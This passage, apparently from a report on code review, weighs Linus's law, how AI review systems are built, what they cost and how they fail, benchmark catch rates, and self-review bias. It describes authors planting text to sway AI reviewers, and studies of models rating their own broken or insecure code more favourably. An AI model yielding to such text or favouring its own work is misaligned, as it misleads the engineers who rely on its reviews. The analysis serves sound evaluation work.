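The researchers discussed this with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more of the variation than traditional measures do. Earlier defects and the amount of recently edited code were more reliable predictors. The same was true of Google's Chrome browser, which they added as a second test. Chrome's developers must have every change reviewed, so its data can only show whether the way people reviewed code made a difference, not how reviewed code compares with unreviewed code.

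Krutauz and colleagues also used a Bayesian network, which models how measures depend on one another, and found no direct link between review and later defects in either project. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and these files went on to have more. A lack of discussion may therefore be a sign of defect-prone code, and making people comment wouldn't necessarily improve the code.

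These findings don't prove that review is useless, because faults caught in review never reach the release and so aren't in the defect counts. A team that reviews its riskiest code most carefully may still find the most defects there. Statistical models can adjust for size and history, but not for every reason the team was worried about the code. A company could better measure how many faults a second reviewer catches by assigning reviewers at random, as Lucent did, or by planting known faults.

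### Linus's law

The most famous claim about the number of reviewers is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, made it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999) and named it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. It became a standard argument that open-source software is safer because anyone can read the code.

In his more formal version, Raymond argued that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will quickly identify almost any problem, and the solution will be obvious to someone. This claim covers everyone who uses or works on a program over its lifetime, and only some of these people ever review a change before it merges.

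Robert Glass called Linus's law a fallacy in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003). He argued that it lacked evidence and that research showed the number of bugs found doesn't keep rising in proportion to the number of reviewers. He put the maximum number of useful reviewers at between two and four, and said that any beyond that find new bugs at a much lower rate.

Diminishing returns alone don't refute Raymond. The formula for independent reviewers already includes them and still reaches 99.9% with ten people. If the remaining faults are hard to find but visible, enough reviewers will find nearly all of them, as Raymond expected, though each fault will take more review effort than the last. If the reviewers all miss the same faults, adding more reviewers of the same kind won't help. Raymond's law also holds only if people look at the code, and if most of them don't, Glass's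 practical advice is hard to dispute.

*Open source software peer review practices*, a study of the Apache web server, suggests that few of the people who could review a change do so. It describes Apache's reviewers as a "potentially large, but actually small, group of self-selected experts" and their reviews as efficient and effective. Openness therefore contributes to the project's success by letting the right experts choose what to review, but that success isn't evidence that crowds find bugs.

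Heartbleed is the usual counterexample. This security hole in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts web traffic, went unnoticed for about two years although anyone could have read the faulty code. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, said of this and other serious holes found in 2014 that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". If he was right, Heartbleed shows that a public codebase can have very few careful readers, and we can't infer from it what many careful readers would have found.

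Some evidence supports Raymond. Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson found in 2020 that Google's popular open-source projects had a 27% higher rate of bug fixes than its less popular ones. If Google writes both to the same standard, more people seem to find more bugs. But many of those people may be users reporting problems they ran into, which works badly for security. A customer locked out of the online shop will complain, but the login fault causes trouble only for the victim of an attack.

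Security holes seem to be a separate problem from ordinary bugs. A 2015 study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, by Felivel Camilo, Andrew Meneely and Meiyappan Nagappan found that the files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most security holes for their size. A team can't assume that reviewers who are good at finding ordinary bugs will also notice security holes.

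In 2014, Meneely and his colleagues also tested Linus's law directly on security holes, analysing 159,254 code reviews and 667 holes that reviewers of Chromium had missed. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to have a hole, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Files were less likely to have one if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed security holes.

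Developers tend to invite more reviewers when a change looks risky, as Microsoft's teams did after a first round of review. Code that handles passwords or data from strangers will therefore have more reviewers and more security holes, but this doesn't show that adding a reviewer makes code less secure. The network that Krutauz and colleagues built also links having more reviewers to having had more defects before. Still, the extra reviewers clearly didn't make risky files as safe as ordinary ones. The finding about experience fits the idea of a blind spot, since someone who has helped fix a security hole knows what one looks like.

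People also cite research on code authors against Linus's law. Meneely and Williams (2009) compared the known security holes in a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with records of who had worked on each file. They repeated the study in 2010 with newer Linux data and two more projects, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that at least six developers had changed were at least four times as likely to have a security hole as other files. This fits the idea that too many people working on a file make it worse, but these people were writing the code, so each of them could add a fault directly. Someone who only reviews a file can add one only if the author follows their bad advice.

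### Two hundred approvals

Even a large number of approvals may mean little. According to Qodo's *Human reviews were never the safest option*, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg recently used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to write a change to Meta's code, and about 200 engineers approved it. Qodo attributes the story to Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers. The account is second-hand and unverified, and Qodo has a commercial interest in making human review look unreliable because it sells AI code review.

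If the story is true, the formula for independent reviewers gives an implausibly reassuring answer. Even if each engineer had only a 1% chance of catching a fault, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 caught it. But the formula assumes that all 200 examined the change, and nobody outside Meta knows how many did. After the first few approvals, an engineer would have had little reason to think that his own review mattered. Many may have approved the change for fun, or to have their name next to the boss's.

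Qodo also raises the problem that an engineer who noticed a fault might not have wanted to block the chief executive's change. This reluctance would lower the catch rate of even the most careful reviewer. It would also affect all the engineers in the same way, so asking another hundred of them wouldn't help much.

One change like this could distort a company's figures too. In the example week of 1,000 changes, 200 approvals on a change that would otherwise have had none would raise the mean number of human reviewers per change from 0.8 to 1.0, but would raise human coverage only from 68% to 68.1%.

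## How AI reviewers examine a change

The simplest way to get an AI review is to give a language model the edits and ask it to find bugs. Cloudflare, which provides security and network services to websites, tried this early on. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised developers to add error handling to functions that already had it, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The company now has up to seven AI agents examine different aspects of each change, and a coordinating agent combines their reports.

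Anthropic's own code also goes to several reviewers, each with a narrow job. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, gives three reasons for preferring them to one "mega-prompt". The reviewers don't share biases and blind spots, one can catch another's mistakes, and none spreads its effort across too many topics.

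Salesforce, a business software company, has a review system called Prizm that groups related edits before anyone reads them. Appajodu and Boyapati explain in *Scaling Code Reviews* that a single AI-written change may include server code, settings, tests and web pages, and a reviewer who reads them file by file can lose track of what they are for.

Strategize Your Career's *AI Wrote More Code. Who Reviews It?*, an engineer's account of his own system, adds that the first files an agent opens influence what it looks for. An agent that starts with a database change may concentrate on whether the team can undo it, and miss a problem it would have seen had it started elsewhere. The engineer offers no measurements, but this effect would explain why an agent given one long list of instructions doesn't check every item equally carefully.

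### What starts a review

A single AI review, like a human approval, doesn't cover later edits. Cloudflare's system reviews a change when a developer opens it and again when she pushes (uploads) new edits. Anthropic sells a product called Code Review, which it modelled on its internal system. Customers choose whether it runs once when a pull request opens, after every push, or only on request, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, runs by default only when someone assigns it to a pull request. Organisations can make it automatic, but it still reviews each pull request only once unless they also set it to review new pushes.

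Until August 2026, a company could turn on Copilot's automatic reviews for a whole codebase and Copilot would still skip changes opened by bots. A bot has no Copilot licence, so GitHub had no account to charge and didn't run the review. Changes from GitHub's own coding agent received only a limited review. GitHub (2026) has since closed both gaps, though an organisation has to switch on a setting and pay for reviews of bots' changes.

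### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer starts with the edits, but it often doesn't see all of them. Cloudflare removes lock files (lists of the exact versions of outside software that a program uses), copies of other people's code, and most generated files. It keeps generated database migrations, which change how a program stores its data. Copilot skips dependency files, logs and SVG images. Skipping files saves the reviewer from reading thousands of generated lines, but an attacker can introduce harmful code by changing which outside package a program uses. A company that hides dependency files from its AI reviewer therefore needs another check for them. Clinton lists this kind of attack among the threats Anthropic designs against.

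A reviewer has to read beyond the edits to find the login fault. The new line sets a counter to zero, but only the surrounding code shows that this happens when someone requests a reset. Cloudflare's specialists can open other files and search the codebase, and Anthropic's agents examine a change in the context of the whole codebase.

A reviewer also needs to know what the change is for. Cloudflare gives its reviewers the change's description and any earlier comments. Salesforce adds the work item that led to the change, previous pull requests and past defects, while Anthropic's internal reviewers can look up past incidents. A record of an earlier attack on the shop's password resets could make the fault much easier to recognise, but the ambiguous description of the fix could mislead an AI reviewer as easily as a person.

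Teams can add their own instructions. Anthropic's product takes them from a file called REVIEW.md and gives the full text to every agent as the highest-priority instructions. Anthropic warns that a long file dilutes the rules that matter most. Copilot used to read only the first 4,000 characters of each instruction file, so it ignored any rule after that point. GitHub (2026) removed that limit in June and, in the same update, let administrators hide chosen files from the reviewer, which protects confidential material but also removes context.

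### Dividing up a large change

At Salesforce, pull requests regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines as developers began to use AI. The time people spent reviewing the largest ones levelled off or fell, which Appajodu and Boyapati took as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with these changes.

Prizm first splits a large change into pieces that a model can process, without cutting a function in half. It sorts the pieces into broad groups by purpose, refines the groups, and then merges those that depend on each other, involve the same files or serve a similar purpose. An edit to the shop's login page would end up next to the edit to the server code behind it, even if they were 15 files apart in the original list.

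Cloudflare divides AI code review by subject. Separate agents cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and whether the instructions for coding agents are up to date. Each agent reads only the edited files relevant to its subject. Cloudflare instructs the security agent, for example, to report ways around a login check but ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found that telling the agents what not to report was the most valuable part of the instructions.

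At Cloudflare, small changes get fewer agents. A change of ten lines or fewer normally goes to the coordinator and one general reviewer, and one of up to 100 lines goes to four agents in total. Bigger changes get the full set, as does any change to a file whose path sounds related to security. The one-line login fix would get every specialist if its file were in a folder called "auth", but perhaps only the general reviewer if the folder were called "customers".

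### From possible faults to a decision

The agents work in parallel and produce a list of possible faults, some of which aren't real. Anthropic's product checks each one against how the code behaves, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. It marks each finding as important, as a minor "nit", or as a bug that existed before the change. The company's internal reviewers must also write a proof that each finding is valid. For the login fix, a proof could follow the code from the reset request to the new line and show that the count returns to zero before anyone opens the email.

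At Cloudflare, the coordinator does this work. It drops speculation, trivial complaints and false alarms, and opens the source code when it isn't sure. It then applies a fixed set of rules:

| What is left | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | Approval |
| Other suggestions, or some warnings but no risk to the live service | Approval with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdrawal of any earlier AI approval |
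| A critical fault or a risk to the live service | Block |

A person can override the result by writing "break glass" in a comment. Cloudflare's engineers did this on 288 of 48,095 changes in the first 30 days, or 0.6%. They may have agreed with nearly all the blocks, or there may have been few to override, since the rules are designed to favour approval.

Anthropic's product never approves or blocks a change. A customer who wants its findings to stop a merge has to write a separate check that reads the number of important findings. According to *The AI-Native Engineer*, by Appajodu, Hardas and Wei, Salesforce's system explains the grouped edits and comments on particular lines, and a person still has to review every pull request.

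Copilot used to only comment on changes, but GitHub is now testing Copilot approvals. If an organisation enables them, a Copilot approval can satisfy a rule that requires an approval, just as a colleague's would.

Before Anthropic trusts a new internal reviewer, a person has to approve its comments, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it.

### When the author pushes a fix

After the author responds to the comments and pushes new edits, the review may start again. Cloudflare's system reviewed the average change 2.7 times. In each new round, the coordinator receives its last report and its earlier comments. It closes comments on faults the author has fixed and repeats comments on faults she hasn't. If a developer replies "won't fix", it treats the matter as settled. If she disagrees and gives a reason, it accepts the reason or argues back.

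The author responding to AI reviewers may also be an agent. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes how a team at OpenAI built a product of about a million lines without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, responds to their comments, and repeats this until all the reviewing agents approve. People may review the change but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own work. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can check, correcting mistakes later is more efficient than waiting. The product was an internal test version with some outside testers, and he warns against assuming that the approach would work elsewhere without similar investment. Leaving mistakes to be corrected later would be much riskier in an online shop's login code.

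The loop ends when the reviewers stop objecting, even if the code is still wrong. If every agent misreads "resets" in the same way, they will all approve the change in the first round. More rounds help with faults that a reviewer can recognize but missed, because a model may notice different things each time it reads the same code.

An AI reviewer may also raise new issues when it reviews a change again. Anthropic suggests telling the reviewer to report only important findings after the first round, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through repeated rounds over style. The rule is reasonable, but it depends on the reviewer recognising what is important. If the reviewer mistakes a new security hole for a minor issue in the second round, it won't report it.

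### Why seven agents aren't seven reviewers

If seven independent reviewers each caught half of all faults, together they would catch more than 99%. A company can't expect seven agents to reach that rate, even if each one reviews well.

Most of the agents look for different faults. The documentation agent, for example, has no reason to check who can request a password reset. Probably only one or two agents might catch the fault in the login fix.

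The agents also have much in common. By default, Cloudflare's security, performance and code-quality agents use models from the same tier. All the specialists follow the same rules and read the same file describing the change. Cloudflare uses a shared file to save money, because processing the same text in seven separate prompts would cost seven times as much. But a misleading description can mislead all of them.

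Clinton's claim that narrow reviewers don't share blind spots is therefore too strong. Separate sessions stop one agent's conclusion from influencing another's, and that kind of influence is one way people come to rely on each other. But two copies of the same model still have the same knowledge. A company has to measure how far their errors overlap.

The coordinator then filters every finding. Suppose the seven agents really were independent and together caught 99% of faults, but the coordinator wrongly discarded one real finding in ten. The system would report only 89% of faults, and adding specialists could not raise this above 90%. If only the security agent could find the login fault, and it had a 50% chance of doing so, the developer would have a 45% chance of hearing about it.

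The company should therefore record one AI review, however many agents or rounds it involved, and keep the details underneath. The record for the login fix might look like this:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI reviews | 1 |
| Rounds | 2 |
| Last version reviewed | The version that merged |
| Agents that finished the last round | 6 of 7 (the security agent ran out of time) |
| Models and instructions | The version of each |
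| Files left out | 1 lock file |
| Findings | 5 reported by agents, 3 discarded by the coordinator |
| Status | Incomplete |
| Human override | None |

It would be generous to say that seven AI agents reviewed this change. A strict count of automated coverage would exclude it, because the agent most likely to find the fault never finished. The discarded findings are also worth keeping. If an attacker later exploits the login fault, the company can use them to find out whether the agents missed the fault or the coordinator discarded their report of it.

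### What a review costs

Published costs for one review range from a few cents to about $25.

| System | Cost per review | Time per review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Code Review | $15 to $25 on average | About 20 minutes on average |
| Cloudflare's system | $1.19 on average | 3 minutes 39 seconds (median) |
| Copilot code review | $0.05 to $1 for the "Lite" setting, $0.25 to $5 for "Balanced" | Usually under 30 seconds |
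| Salesforce's Prizm | No published figure | Up to 5 minutes for large changes |

These figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic's is the price customers pay, while Cloudflare's is its own running cost and counts one of its models as free because that model runs on Cloudflare's platform. Copilot's leaves out the charge for the computers that gather context, and its time figure comes from a July 2026 guide that is older than the prices. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the product as built for depth rather than speed, and as more expensive than lighter tools. The price alone doesn't show how many more faults it finds.

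For the company with 1,000 changes a week, reviewing each change once at $20 a review would cost about $20,000 a week. Reviewing each change 2.7 times, as Cloudflare does, would cost $54,000. The same 2,700 reviews would cost about $3,200 at Cloudflare's average cost per review. A company paying $20 a review has a strong reason to review each change only once, which would leave later edits unread.

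Spending caps reduce coverage more directly. Suppose the company merges 4,000 changes a month, pays $20 per review, and caps spending at $60,000. The money runs out after 3,000 changes, so automated coverage is 75%. The last 1,000 changes of the month get no automated review, and some of them may affect payments or logins. When a customer reaches its cap, Anthropic's product posts a comment saying that it skipped the review, and resumes reviewing in the next billing period.

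Copilot reviews also stop when the budget that pays for them runs out. A developer's own credits are shared with other Copilot features, so if her coding agent uses them up, she may have none left for reviewing its work.

Spending less on safer changes makes more sense than stopping reviews on the 23rd of the month. Cloudflare's smallest reviews cost an average of $0.20, and its full reviews, which made up about 60% of the total number, cost $1.68. If every review had cost $1.68, the total cost would have been about 40% higher, though this overstates the saving because a typo is cheap to review even with seven agents. Clinton expects Anthropic's total cost to rise with the amount of code, but the cost of each review to fall.

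### Reviews that fail quietly

An AI review can fail and still look successful. Anthropic's Code Review, for example, always reports a "neutral" result to GitHub, even if it crashed or timed out, and it doesn't retry automatically. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that "neutral" counts as a pass when a check is required before merging. A change can therefore merge after a review that timed out or found a serious bug, even though a team that requires Code Review may think it has guaranteed an AI review of every change.

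Anthropic chose the neutral result so its product would never delay a customer's work. A team that wants a guarantee can add its own check that passes only if the review finished and found nothing important. GitHub also has a "timed out" result, which usually means someone has to look before the merge, according to GitHub's *Status checks*.

Part of a review can also fail. Cloudflare stops most specialist agents after five minutes and the whole group after 25. If the final comment doesn't mention that the security agent ran out of time, a developer may assume it found no problems. When a model is unavailable, Cloudflare switches to an older one, and Copilot falls back to a more limited review if the service that gathers context fails. Both are better than no review, but a simple coverage figure would count them as full reviews.

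Some changes are too large to process properly. Until August 2026, Copilot couldn't review a pull request of more than 300 files or 20,000 lines. GitHub has removed that limit, but a model can still take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Cloudflare issues a warning when the coordinator's input is likely to fill more than half of that window.

Even a small change may depend on context that an AI reviewer can't see. Cloudflare says its agents can notice that a change alters how other programs must communicate with a service, but can't verify that someone has updated all those programs. The agents also don't know why engineers designed a system the way they did. Cloudflare therefore doesn't consider its AI review system a replacement for human review.

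Too many comments can be as bad as too few, because developers learn to ignore them. Cloudflare deliberately keeps the number of findings low, at an average of 1.2 per review. Anthropic lets developers rate each comment, and GitHub now lets them mark one as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". This feedback helps the companies reduce false alarms, but it doesn't show which problems the reviewer missed. A company that relies only on these ratings could end up with a reviewer that developers like because it rarely comments.

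The author of a change controls much of what the reviewer reads. A code comment or description can include text meant to influence the AI reviewer rather than inform colleagues. Cloudflare removes markers that could make an author's text look like part of the system's own instructions. Copilot takes its instructions from the branch under review, so a team can test new instructions before merging them, but an author can also change the rules for the review of her own work. If a trusted colleague were the code owner of the instruction files, that colleague would at least have to approve the new rules before they merged.

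Clinton argues that if someone manipulates one of several reviewers, the others can catch the mistake. This works best when the reviewers read different things. Manipulative text in the description that all seven agents share may influence every one of them.

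## What AI reviewers catch and whether they count as independent

An AI reviewer may complete its review and still miss a fault. Measuring how often this happens requires changes with known faults, which public pull requests rarely list. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) instead examined whether developers merged the changes that AI reviewers had commented on.

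One study used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from coding agents, and kept 3,109 that had comments from people or review bots. On 2,456 of these, the reviewers commented without formally approving the change or asking for edits.

| Who commented | Changes | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bots | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Bots and people | 999 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
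| Only people | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Changes with only bot comments merged much less often, but this doesn't show that the bots reviewed them badly. A maintainer who doesn't want a change may not comment on it, leaving only the bot's comments. A bot may also find a serious fault that gives the maintainer a good reason to close the change.

Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for part of the gap. For the 98 closed changes with only bot comments, they calculated a signal ratio, the share of comments containing keywords about important problems such as crashes, security holes or poor performance. The ratio was 30% or lower for 59 of these changes, and Copilot's average was about 20%.

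The researchers didn't calculate the ratio for the 127 changes that merged, so those may have had equally noisy comments. Keywords are also a crude test. A comment that the login fix "clears the count too early" identifies the fault exactly, but could count as noise because it doesn't mention a crash or a vulnerability. The bot with the most closed changes, 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security bot, which mostly posts results from rule-based scanning.

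### Tests with known bugs

A better test gives an AI reviewer an old change that caused a bug and checks whether the review mentions it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a benchmark, CRBugBench, with 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other half, people found the bug only after the merge, and the researchers traced it to the change that caused it.

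The AI reviewer gets the codebase as it was at the time, along with the change's title and description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It ranks its findings by severity, and a panel of three language models decides whether any of the top five describes the known bug. The panel agreed almost perfectly with people on a sample of 40 reviews.

| Model | Caught, of bugs that human reviewers found before the merge | Caught, of bugs that people found after the merge |
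|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 55% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 23% |

Claude Opus 5 caught 72% of all the bugs. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 48%, so even catch rates from early 2026 are a poor guide to what a current model can do.

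Every model caught fewer of the bugs that human reviewers had missed than of the bugs the reviewers had caught. Bugs that are hard for people to find seem to be hard for models too, perhaps because finding them requires information that isn't in the change.

The models' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes, from two private codebases at a large company. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the edits alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and this difference explains about a fifth of the drop. Some of the open-source bugs and their fixes may also have been in the models' training data. Yang and colleagues are certain that the private code wasn't, so the private results are probably a better guide for a company with a large codebase of its own.

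The models also missed more bugs in bigger changes. After allowing for size and other differences, their odds of catching a bug in a bug fix were about half their odds in a change that added a feature. Yang and colleagues suspect that the reviewer focuses on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it does. The login fix does let locked-out customers back in, so a reviewer may overlook its other effects.

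The six most capable models opened the faulty file in 96% of their reviews but reported the bug in only 56%. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

Catch rates were much lower on another benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). It tested eight combinations of models and instructions on 174 changes to Python projects, and the best combination caught about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, caught 8%.

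The two benchmarks' results differ less than they seem to. Pereira and colleagues tested older or smaller models, and only on bugs that had survived until after the merge. GPT-5 mini caught 34% of the bugs in CR-Bench and 33% of the post-merge bugs in CRBugBench. The close match may be partly luck, because the two tests gave the model different instructions and tools.

Neither benchmark can measure what share of all faults an AI reviewer catches, because a fault has to be found before it can become a test case. Both datasets therefore leave out faults that nobody has noticed, such as an undetected weakening of a login check.

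### False alarms

The number of false alarms matters as well as the catch rate, because a reviewer that flagged every line would catch every bug. CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, but the researchers were looking for only one known bug in each. The other findings could be real bugs that nobody had noticed, reasonable suggestions or mistakes.

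Pereira and colleagues asked language models to judge whether each review comment was useful, even if it was unrelated to the known bug. The models rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, although the tool missed 92% of the known bugs. The 78% is a rough figure because some models rated more comments as useful than others did. When three developers labeled 60 comments, one of the models matched the majority label on 72% of them.

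AI reviewers raise some false alarms because they misjudge whether code does what it should. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often concluded that correct code didn't meet its requirements. If this happens often in practice, a team that lets an AI reviewer block changes will spend time defending good code.

How often developers address review comments is another rough measure. According to an earlier analysis that Chowdhury and colleagues cite, developers addressed 60% of human review comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers. Developers can ignore correct comments, so the unaddressed AI comments weren't necessarily wrong, but even a correct comment doesn't lead to a fix unless someone acts on it.

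### What Anthropic's figures can support

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's own pull requests received substantive review comments before the company introduced its AI review system, and 54% did afterwards.

This shows that developers get written feedback on many more changes, but not how many faults the comments identified or how many the reviewers missed. The figure also combines people's comments with the AI's, so it can't measure human review. When a company runs an AI reviewer on nearly every change, the share of changes with comments will rise even if people read no more code than before.

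Anthropic also says that engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true rate of false alarms could be higher, because an engineer who ignores a wrong finding, or makes an unnecessary edit in response, doesn't mark anything. The system reported findings on 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, at an average of 7.5 issues each, so it would be easy to leave some unmarked.

*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic ran its AI reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had already got past the company's tests and reviewers, so the test measures what an AI review might add to the existing process, not the reviewer's overall catch rate.

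Suppose a company's developers introduce 100 faults. Human reviewers catch 80, and the other 20 reach customers. If an AI reviewer would catch a third of those 20, adding it reduces the number that reach customers to about 13. If the company instead replaces its human reviewers with the AI reviewer, the result depends mostly on the 80 faults that people used to catch, and the retrospective test didn't include any of these. If the AI reviewer caught 60 of them, about 33 faults would reach customers, up from 20 with human reviewers alone.

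Even as an estimate of what AI review adds, a third could be too high or too low. It covers only bugs in one product that were serious enough to cause an incident. It would be too high if the reviewer could look up those incidents, as Anthropic's internal reviewers normally can, and too low for today's reviewers if the models have improved since. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms these reviews would have produced, so we can't tell how much work finding the bugs would have taken.

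### When a model reviews its own code

The AI reviewer is often the same model that wrote the code. Whether this is a problem seems to depend partly on whether it reviews the code in the same conversation.

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked models to fix real software bugs and then rate the fixes from 0 to 10. When a model rated fixes in a new conversation, it had a 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one. This chance fell to 92% when the model rated a fix later in the conversation where it had written it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. The drops came mainly from higher ratings for broken fixes.

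All ten models studied showed this bias, though not on every task, and giving them longer to reason didn't reliably reduce it. In one test, a model was five times more likely to approve insecure code when the conversation made the code look like its own work. Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The conversation seems to matter more than being told who wrote the code, so hiding the author probably isn't enough. Starting a new session takes little effort and removes this particular problem.

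A fresh session may not make the model much better at finding faults, though. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) claimed that a model finds more errors in its own work if it sees only the finished product in a fresh session. In a later paper by the same author, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points on a combined score for errors found and false alarms, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

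Song's experiment is still useful because it compares several arrangements on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, ten of them Python code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Song then had Claude and three other models review the work.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
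| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 28% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |

The other three models worked in fresh sessions and saw only the finished work, as Claude did in its fresh session. The right-hand column is probably too low for all of them, because real errors that nobody had planted counted as false alarms.

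These results need more caution than most. Song is the only author, and he discloses that the records of Claude's reviews don't include its original output, so nobody can verify them. He excluded one set of 30 reviews because he couldn't confirm they were genuine. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the results by hand.

A fresh session also can't fill gaps in the model's knowledge. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models modernised old code and then judged whether their new version still behaved the same way. The new version behaved differently in 262 cases, and the model that wrote it approved 32% of them. Five models missed almost none of their own mistakes, while five others missed between 20% and all of them. The model that most often changed the code's behaviour caught every one of its own errors, so being bad at writing the code didn't make it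 bad at reviewing it. A company therefore has to test the particular model it uses.

### When a different model reviews it

In Song's experiment, using a different model for the second review seems to help. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two fresh reviews by Claude.

But the mixed pair may have done better than the two Claude reviews simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 of the 150 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't significant. The mixed pair also found less than the roughly 64% of errors expected if Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, so the two models missed the same errors more often than chance would predict.

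Yang and colleagues compared models with more similar catch rates. They tested one set of three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol and another set with one review each by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A coordinating agent merged the findings from each set into one list.

| Arrangement | Average catch rate in the top five findings |
|---|---|
| One review by GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% |
| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% |
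| Three reviews by different models | 60% |
| Three independent reviews, in theory | 92% |

Using three different models was no better than using one model three times. Both arrangements cost over three times as much as a single review and raised the catch rate by only three or four points. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings raised the rate by about five points at roughly the same cost. The coordinator may have discarded some correct findings or ranked them below fifth place, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 61% and 92%.

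Studies of AI-written code also suggest that models' mistakes are not fully independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested whether several versions of a program could correct each other's mistakes by voting. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages or prompts, but voting gave less than half the improvement expected from independent versions, and no combination beat the best single model. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found that programs by different coding agents often failed on exactly the same tests.

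These experiments tested models writing code, not reviewing it. A model that makes a mistake when writing code may still recognise it in code it didn't write. But if models from two companies tend to make the same mistake, one may write it and the other may accept it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train on overlapping public data and test their models on the same benchmarks, which could lead rival companies' models to make the same mistakes. Coming from different companies is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent. The problem may get worse as models improve. Song cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

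*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also argues that a mix of models can't correct a mistake in the specification itself, such as the ambiguous request behind the login fix.

### Separate agents on the same model

Clinton says Anthropic's narrowly focused agents don't share blind spots. Two experiments indicate roughly how much reviews by the same model overlap.

In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews by Claude shared about 52% of their combined findings, compared with 46% for one review by each of Claude and GPT-5.4. Repeating a review with the same model therefore turns up different errors, and switching to GPT-5.4 reduced the overlap only a little.

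*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) has a clearer example of a shared blind spot. One of its test programs used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known values. In five separate reviews, Claude warned about how the data was sorted but declared the program correct. A sixth review would probably have missed the error too. The experiment covered only five programs, and Claude found every planted bug in some of the others.

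All five reviews had the same instructions, while Anthropic's agents have different ones, so neither experiment directly tests Clinton's claim. An agent told to check the financial method might have found the mistake. Anthropic's security team tests new reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how often each agent missed a planted fault in those tests and how often all of them missed the same one.

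### How often AI reviews its own work

AI coding agents commonly review code they wrote themselves. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to do this. Kerner (2026) reports in the news site VentureBeat that 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe took part in the survey, and 325 finished it.

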